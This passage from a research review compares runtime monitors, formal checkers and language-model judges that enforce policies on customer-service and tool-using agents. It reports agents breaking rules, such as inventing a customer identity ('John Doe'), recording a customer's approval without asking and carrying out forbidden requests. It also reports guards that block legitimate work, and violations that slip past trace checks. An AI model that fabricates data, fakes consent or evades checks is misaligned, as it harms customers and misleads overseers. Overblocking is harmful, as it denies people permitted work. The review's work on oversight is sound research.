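Language-model judges matter most for violations that formal checks don't cover. Of the 466 corrupt successes in CXBench, the judge alone rejected 329, the formal rules alone rejected 38, and both rejected the remaining 99.

Yu and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a human expert on 120 runs, and the two agreed on 88% of them. The expert marked 93 runs as breaking the required process and the judge marked 87, so the judge was slightly too lenient overall. The researchers had used these runs to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. On a set of 720 runs, replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra raised the share rated full successes only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

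In the τ-bench study, Cao and colleagues confirmed 94% to 95% of the corrupt successes they read. This shows that the judge rarely raised false alarms in that domain, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and a model may miss mistakes that it tends to make.

Errors of this size matter much more when few runs break a rule than when most do. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 2% of runs are bad, it will flag 6.7% of all runs, and almost three quarters of those flags will be false. False flags could explain part of the difference between LeanGuard's 2.0% and the judge's 9.7%.

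Sankar and colleagues' guarded runs show what such disagreements are about. The judge objected to 182 calls that LeanGuard had allowed:

| What the judge objected to | Calls |
|---|---|
| Missing consent, although LeanGuard had a record of it | 71 |
| A rule that LeanGuard had checked against facts the judge couldn't see | 37 |
| The order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 23 |
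| A transfer to a human employee | 23 |
| Missing consent for an action that LeanGuard doesn't require consent for | 18 |
| Other calls, including lookups that changed nothing | 10 |

The judge wasn't always at fault, because some of the consent records were wrong. The written policies do cover transfers, although the formal rules leave them out. But the policies don't regulate the order in which an agent handles requests, so the 23 objections about order have no basis in them.

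### Failed calls, failed tasks and hidden effects

Some widely used measures can be mistaken for violation rates. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often every call in a run can execute. A deterministic program checks that each tool exists, that the arguments fit and that the data a call depends on is available.

On 200 tasks from BFCL, a test of multi-step function calling, GPT-5.4 had no failed calls in 69% of runs and completed 61% of the tasks. When it also had to follow a plan that nobody had checked, it completed 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of runs had no failed calls. In most of the other runs, the agent recovered from the failure. Counting failed calls can't replace checking whether the agent followed its rules, because a failed lookup does almost no harm, while a refund to the wrong person executes without error.

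*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a different benchmark from the similarly named SOPBench, tested agents on over 1,800 tasks with industrial procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods. Two common agent designs completed an average of 27% and 48% of the tasks. Their failure rates aren't violation rates either, because an agent may follow every step and still misclassify a package, or skip a required check and classify it correctly.

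Checks of the trace and the final state can also miss a violation. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents ...* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a script called `audit.py` while editing a document. The script secretly creates a forbidden directory, and a later cleanup step deletes it. The trace shows only that the agent ran the script, and the final state shows no violation.

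The RAS-Eval framework expresses its rules in temporal logic over both the tool calls and the state of the machine. It observes only the parts of the machine that the rules refer to, which keeps the computation low enough to check the rules throughout the run. In the example, it detects the violation as soon as the directory appears. Fu and colleagues tested agents on 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks, and found insecure behavior even with strong defenses in place.

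### Simulated customers and older models

In the customer-service studies, the simulated customer's mistakes can affect the result. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry the action out. In a few cases the benchmark then counted the run as a success by accident.

The mix of tasks also affects the rates. Yu and colleagues built every CXBench task around explicit process requirements, and AgentPex selected runs so that about 35% would be successes. A real shop, where many customers only want to know where their parcel is, would probably see fewer violations per run, though some customers might push the agent harder than simulated ones do.

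The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are now out of date, and GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 are no longer current either. Newer models seem to break fewer rules when the rules stay the same. In CXBench, GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 SOPBench runs with known violations, of which 417 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 from GPT-5, though these are counts, not rates.

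Newer models don't always have lower published rates, however. GPT-5.4's corrupt share was 68% in CXBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5 in τ-bench, most likely because the benchmarks' tasks and requirements differ.

None of the rates above comes from the strongest models of late 2026 or from conversations with real customers. The most recent large models tested as agents are GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, and GPT-6 Astra appears only as a judge. A company can measure its own agent's rate by running a monitor in a log-only mode like the one in AWS's gateway.

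## What enforcement does to task completion

After a monitor refuses a call, the agent may finish the task in a permitted way, repeat the call, or give up. In some experiments, agents complete more tasks properly with a monitor than without one, but in one experiment they complete almost none properly either way.

### After a refusal

Suppose the agent tries to refund the kettle before it has requested approval. Existing systems can respond in several ways:

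| Response | What happens to the early refund |
|---|---|
| Bare denial | The agent learns only that the call didn't run. |
| Rule and hint | The agent also learns which rule it broke and that it should call `approve` first. |
| Redirection | The monitor replaces the refund with a safe call. |
| Escalation | A member of staff decides. |
| Regeneration | The system deletes the refund and has the model write another call. |
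| Repair | A program looks for a similar refund that the rules allow. Here it finds none, because no change to the arguments supplies the approval. |

In ContrAgent, each contract specifies whether to block, redirect or escalate, and the message to the agent may name the call to make next. ContrAgent can also give instructions before the agent breaks a rule. If a rule requires a confirmation as the very next call after a refund, ContrAgent accepts the refund and immediately tells the agent to make the confirmation call.

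Sankar and colleagues tested whether explaining denials helps agents. Five Qwen models attempted 278 τ²-bench tasks under LeanGuard, once with bare denials and once with denials that included the broken rule and a hint. With explanations, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that the agent carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Both shares are low partly because many refused actions could never become permissible, such as telecom agents' attempts to operate the customer's phone.

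Explanations also raised task success for four of the five models, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The largest model's success fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, but the explanations can't be the main cause. It solved 43 tasks only when denials came without explanations, and in 35 of those, the agent in the version with explanations never received a denial, so it never saw an explanation. With one run per task, differences of this size can easily arise by chance.

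### Regeneration in Agent-C

Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, intervenes while the model is still writing. With an open-weight model, it works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool. If it writes ordinary text instead, Agent-C asks the solver whether the session may end here.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If a value has the wrong type, Agent-C deletes that argument and has the model write it again.
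3. When the call is complete, Agent-C uses the solver to check it against the rules.
4. If the call passes, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call, makes the same violation less likely and returns to step 1.
5. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context, and the model continues from there.

In the kettle example, the model might write `refund` too early. Step 4 discards that `refund`, so it never becomes part of the conversation, and the model might write `approve` on the next attempt.

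Step 4 requires the model's probabilities for every possible next token, which commercial providers don't reveal. With Claude or GPT-5, Agent-C therefore waits for a whole call, checks it and, if the call fails the check, sends the entire prompt again. In the published algorithm, the prompt stays the same until the attempts run out. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude at temperature 0, where a model usually gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the error message in step 5 probably helped Claude more than the repeated attempts did.

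With Qwen3-8B, the agent properly completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C used deletion, the finer control, compared with 36.5% when it sent the prompt again. The agent also wrote 40% fewer tokens with deletion. Both versions obeyed every rule.

### Repairs with a proof

LeanGuard's repair search, which proves in Lean that the policy allows its result, starts from a refused call with arguments *x* and looks for new arguments *x′* such that:

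```
x' is on a finite list of candidate edits,
the edit from x to x' preserves what the user wanted, and
the policy allows the call with x'
```

Sankar and colleagues ran the search on 1,613 recorded refusals. Only 252 of these were due to the values of the arguments, and the search repaired 88 of them, taking a median of two milliseconds. In 64 cases, it redirected a refund to the original payment method. In another 18, it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate.

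The proof doesn't show that the customer would accept the repaired call. For example, a customer who asked for a refund to a gift card may not want the money back on a credit card. Whether the customer would accept it depends on the second condition, which someone has to write for each kind of edit. The repaired call would still need to pass LeanGuard's normal checks, including the one for the customer's confirmation.

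The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those runs succeeded. Seven of the other 66 succeeded. This suggests that the repairs would help, but agents that find the correct call are probably also better at the rest of the task.

### When blocking can raise safe success

Safe success is total success minus corrupt success. By the formal checker's count, the refund agent's safe success rate over its ten recorded runs is 80% minus 20%, or 60%.

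Now suppose a monitor enforces exactly the rules that the researchers use for scoring. It never interferes with a run that would have obeyed them, so it can't reduce safe success. It can only interrupt the runs that would have broken a rule, and some of those may still end well:

```
S = share of runs with the right result, without a monitor
U = share of runs with the right result and a violation
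V = share of runs with any violation
r = share of the violating runs that end correctly after a refusal

safe success without the monitor  =  S - U
safe success with the monitor     =  S - U + rV
```

Three of the ten runs contained a violation, so safe success with a monitor would lie between 60%, if the agent never recovered from being blocked, and 90%, if it always did. The monitor blocks every violation, so total success would be the same as safe success. It would fall below the original 80% unless the agent recovered in at least two of the three runs. With one recovery, for example, the monitor would raise safe success from 60% to 70% but lower total success from 80% to 70%.

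The argument assumes that the monitor changes nothing else about a run. It can fail if the monitor uses up the agent's time, applies stricter rules than those used for scoring, or misjudges calls.

### Agent-C's results

What Kamath and colleagues call utility is safe success, because it counts only completed tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules. They ran each agent three times on τ-bench. The last column below is an estimate of *r*, calculated from their figures with the formula above:

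| | Runs with a violation, unguarded | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, Agent-C | Implied recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retail** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% | 40% |
| **Airline** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 5% |
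| GPT-5 | 28.7% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3% | 12.0% | 39.3% | 42% |

Safe success rose in every row, as the formula predicts for a monitor that enforces the scoring rules. The small models gained the most because they had broken the most rules. The estimates of *r* are rough, especially for the airline tasks, where Claude's gain is less than one task out of 50. They also include tasks where the right result is to change nothing, so a refusal alone may be enough to succeed.

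Kamath and colleagues don't report total success, so these results don't show that Agent-C raises it. Without Agent-C, Claude broke a rule in 30% of its airline runs. If many of those runs reached the right result, Claude's total success without Agent-C was well above 42%, and Agent-C reduced it.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer demands something forbidden. Claude carried out the harmful request in 29% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. But Agent-C slowed Qwen3-32B, which averaged 480 seconds per task on the ordinary retail and airline tasks with Agent-C and 333 without it.

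### Why safe success stayed low in "The Verifier Tax"

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, also used τ-bench but got very different results. They tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. In the guarded version, the same model planned the next step, proposed a call and then, with the policy's safety rules in its prompt, approved or rejected the call. After a rejection, it could revise the proposal.

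| | Total success, unguarded | Total success, guarded | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, and adding it didn't lower the rate in any of the four settings. The verifier therefore failed to fix the agents, but the experiment doesn't show that enforcement made them worse. Enforcement did increase computation, with the guarded agents processing 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

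#### Searches with invented names

Most of the corrupt successes in retail came from the agent using invented data or an identifier with no source in its earlier results. An audit found this violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

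The verifier's prompt required it to approve every search for a customer's identity. This is sensible, because an agent has to search before it knows who the customer is, but the audit penalised this kind of call most often. Because the verifier had to approve these searches, the 94% interception rate, also from GPT-OSS-20B in retail, can hardly include them.

Sah and colleagues propose a formal check that each identifier appeared earlier in the session. This check would have stopped the search for John Doe, as long as the trace included what the customer had typed.

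#### Other explanations

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B is smaller than both of these models and reached a safe success rate of 42% on the same retail tasks with Agent-C. The simulated customer may have mattered more. Sah and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to simulate the customer, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two papers also defined violations differently. Under Agent-C's rules, an agent that searches with an invented name breaks no rule unless it then opens an order that doesn't belong to the customer it found.

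In a separate test of turn limits, Sah and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B between 10 and 80 turns per retail task. Its total success rose from 3.2% with 15 turns to 5.2% with 30 and then stopped rising, while safe success stayed near zero. GLM-4-9B did need its longer limit of 30 turns. Stopping its guarded airline runs after 15 would have reduced total success from 25.3% to 20.7%.

After three rejections in a row, the system ran the agent's last proposal anyway, which a monitor in the usual sense would never do. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures changed the result in one setting, by a single run.

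Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recover from a rejection, but some of their evidence is thin. They report that GPT-OSS-20B never recovered after safety rejections in retail tasks, but there were only three cases. In airline tasks, it recovered in 8 of 25 (32%).

Dantas and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that agents recover poorly because models may have seen few refusals in training, which makes a refusal an unfamiliar situation. An agent that makes mistakes at a rate of ε per step normally makes about *T*ε mistakes in *T* steps. But if each mistake leads to another unfamiliar situation, the total can grow in proportion to *T*²ε.

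In Sah and colleagues' data, rejections by the verifier went with only a small drop in task completion. Guarded runs succeeded 21.3% of the time when the verifier rejected nothing and no tool returned an error, and 18.7% of the time when there were rejections but no tool errors. The success rate fell to 13.1% with tool errors alone and 7.7% with both. Harder tasks probably produce more rejections and more errors, so even these differences may overstate the harm that rejections do.

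### Model guards and formal monitors on the same tasks

Xiao and colleagues compared different kinds of guard directly. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on 40 SOPBench tasks in each of seven domains. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks on which it correctly held back.

| | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
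|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The second model was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most of the legitimate work. In the hotel domain, the unguarded agent completed every permitted task and every forbidden one. It completed 15% of the permitted tasks when the second model checked its calls, and it completed all of them when ContrAgent did.

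An agent with the procedure in its prompt also refused too often, especially when the procedure was long. Its success rate fell from 87% on the tasks with the fewest constraints to 18% on those with ten or more. ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% in every group.

In healthcare, ContrAgent reduced the success rate from 90% to 83%, because the agent didn't try again after receiving the explanation for a refusal. PolicyGuide avoids some of these failures by telling the agent its next step before the agent proposes a risky call.

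SOPBench is a favourable test for ContrAgent because contracts compiled from the benchmark's own constraint trees closely match the rules used for scoring. A business that translates a prose policy into contracts would probably block more legitimate calls.

Kamath and colleagues' experiment includes a similar comparison. DynaGuard, a guard that uses an 8-billion-parameter model to read the policy and judge each call, reduced Qwen3-32B's safe success on retail tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%. A monitor that enforced the scoring rules exactly would not have lowered safe success, so DynaGuard must have obstructed runs that were going well. On airline tasks, however, safe success barely changed for Qwen3-32B and rose for the two smaller Qwen3 models.

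### How much the policy permits

A formal monitor can also block useful work if its policy is too strict or the facts it receives are wrong. In Sankar and colleagues' tests on τ²-bench, total success changed as follows:

| | Unguarded | LeanGuard, bare denial | LeanGuard, rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
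| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss of 1.8 points with explanations isn't statistically significant, and safe success may not have fallen. If all 28 unguarded runs in which a forbidden call changed data reached the right result, safe success without LeanGuard was at most 70.7%.

Even if all 28 runs had been successful retail runs, they would account for only 4.9 of the 7.9 points lost in retail. Some of the rest may come from violations of the consent rules, which the replay of the unguarded runs couldn't detect. Another likely cause is a LeanGuard rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the shop's written policy. This rule applied to 158 of the calls that LeanGuard stopped. A fault in how the surrounding software handled prices blocked another 72 calls that broke no rule.

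On DTap, the policy gave agents no permission to change anything. Their success on tasks without an attack fell from 53.1% to 12.5%:

| DTap domain | Success with LeanGuard |
|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.3% |
| Customer service | 29.0% |
| File system | 3.0% |
| Medical | 0.3% |
| Travel, finance and legal | 0.0% |

In telecom, where tasks rarely require changes, the agent succeeded as often with LeanGuard as without it. In most other domains, the agent had to make a change such as a booking or a trade, and explaining a refusal could not have given it permission to make that change. In the medical domain, LeanGuard blocked the agent from registering patients, so nearly every later step failed too.

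The same policy cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Part of that protection comes from forbidding everything that changes data, so it would probably be weaker under a policy that allowed the changes agents need to make to complete their tasks. Sapien instead writes permissions for each task, and under its policies agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

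### What full conformance covers

Agent-C's 100% conformance and LeanGuard's record of no forbidden calls are both measured against the written rules. Both results follow from the systems' design, because each system lets a call through only if its rules allow it. Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B again reached 100% conformance, and its safe success was 42.1%, the same as with the hand-written rules. The safe success result is more informative, since Agent-C would produce full conformance to any rules it could satisfy.

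Some of those rules require the customer's approval. In Kamath and colleagues' version of τ-bench, the agent records an approval by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`, which does nothing else. An agent that called it without asking the customer would still conform to the specification.

An agent that fully conforms to the rules can still commit violations they don't cover. In LeanGuard's tests, the language-model judge flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and explanations, though some of the flags in the second group were wrong. On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, but LeanGuard didn't allow a call that changed data in any of them. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

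### How the 2026 review grades the evidence

Dantas and colleagues graded the main claims in 38 studies with GRADE, a scheme that medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence. Each claim starts at "High" and loses a level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, an artificial or narrow setting, and too little data. "Very Low" is the bottom grade and means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. Seven of the nine claims received it, including both that concern enforcement:

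| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement reduces safe success. | Sah and colleagues | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains. | Agent-C and AgentSpec | Very Low |

Both claims lost three levels because the studies had weaknesses, covered a narrow setting and provided too little data. Nobody has replicated Sah and colleagues' figures. Dantas and colleagues mention two other benchmarks with a similar gap between finishing tasks and finishing them safely. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety constraint, but the experiment had no monitor. On the other, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably.

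The study behind the claim that enforcement reduces safe success found no reduction, so even a low grade is too generous for that claim. The agent that searched for John Doe had no verifier blocking it, so its search doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' other suggestion, that agents invent identifiers to get around a block.

The review's grade for Agent-C fits the gains in task success better than the conformance figure. Conformance to the written rules follows from a proof, so new experiments would change that figure only if the software had a bug or the assumptions failed. The gains in task success come from one study of two simulated businesses, and different tasks could change them a lot. The review doesn't grade the experiments with ContrAgent and LeanGuard, which came after its main search ended in May 2026.
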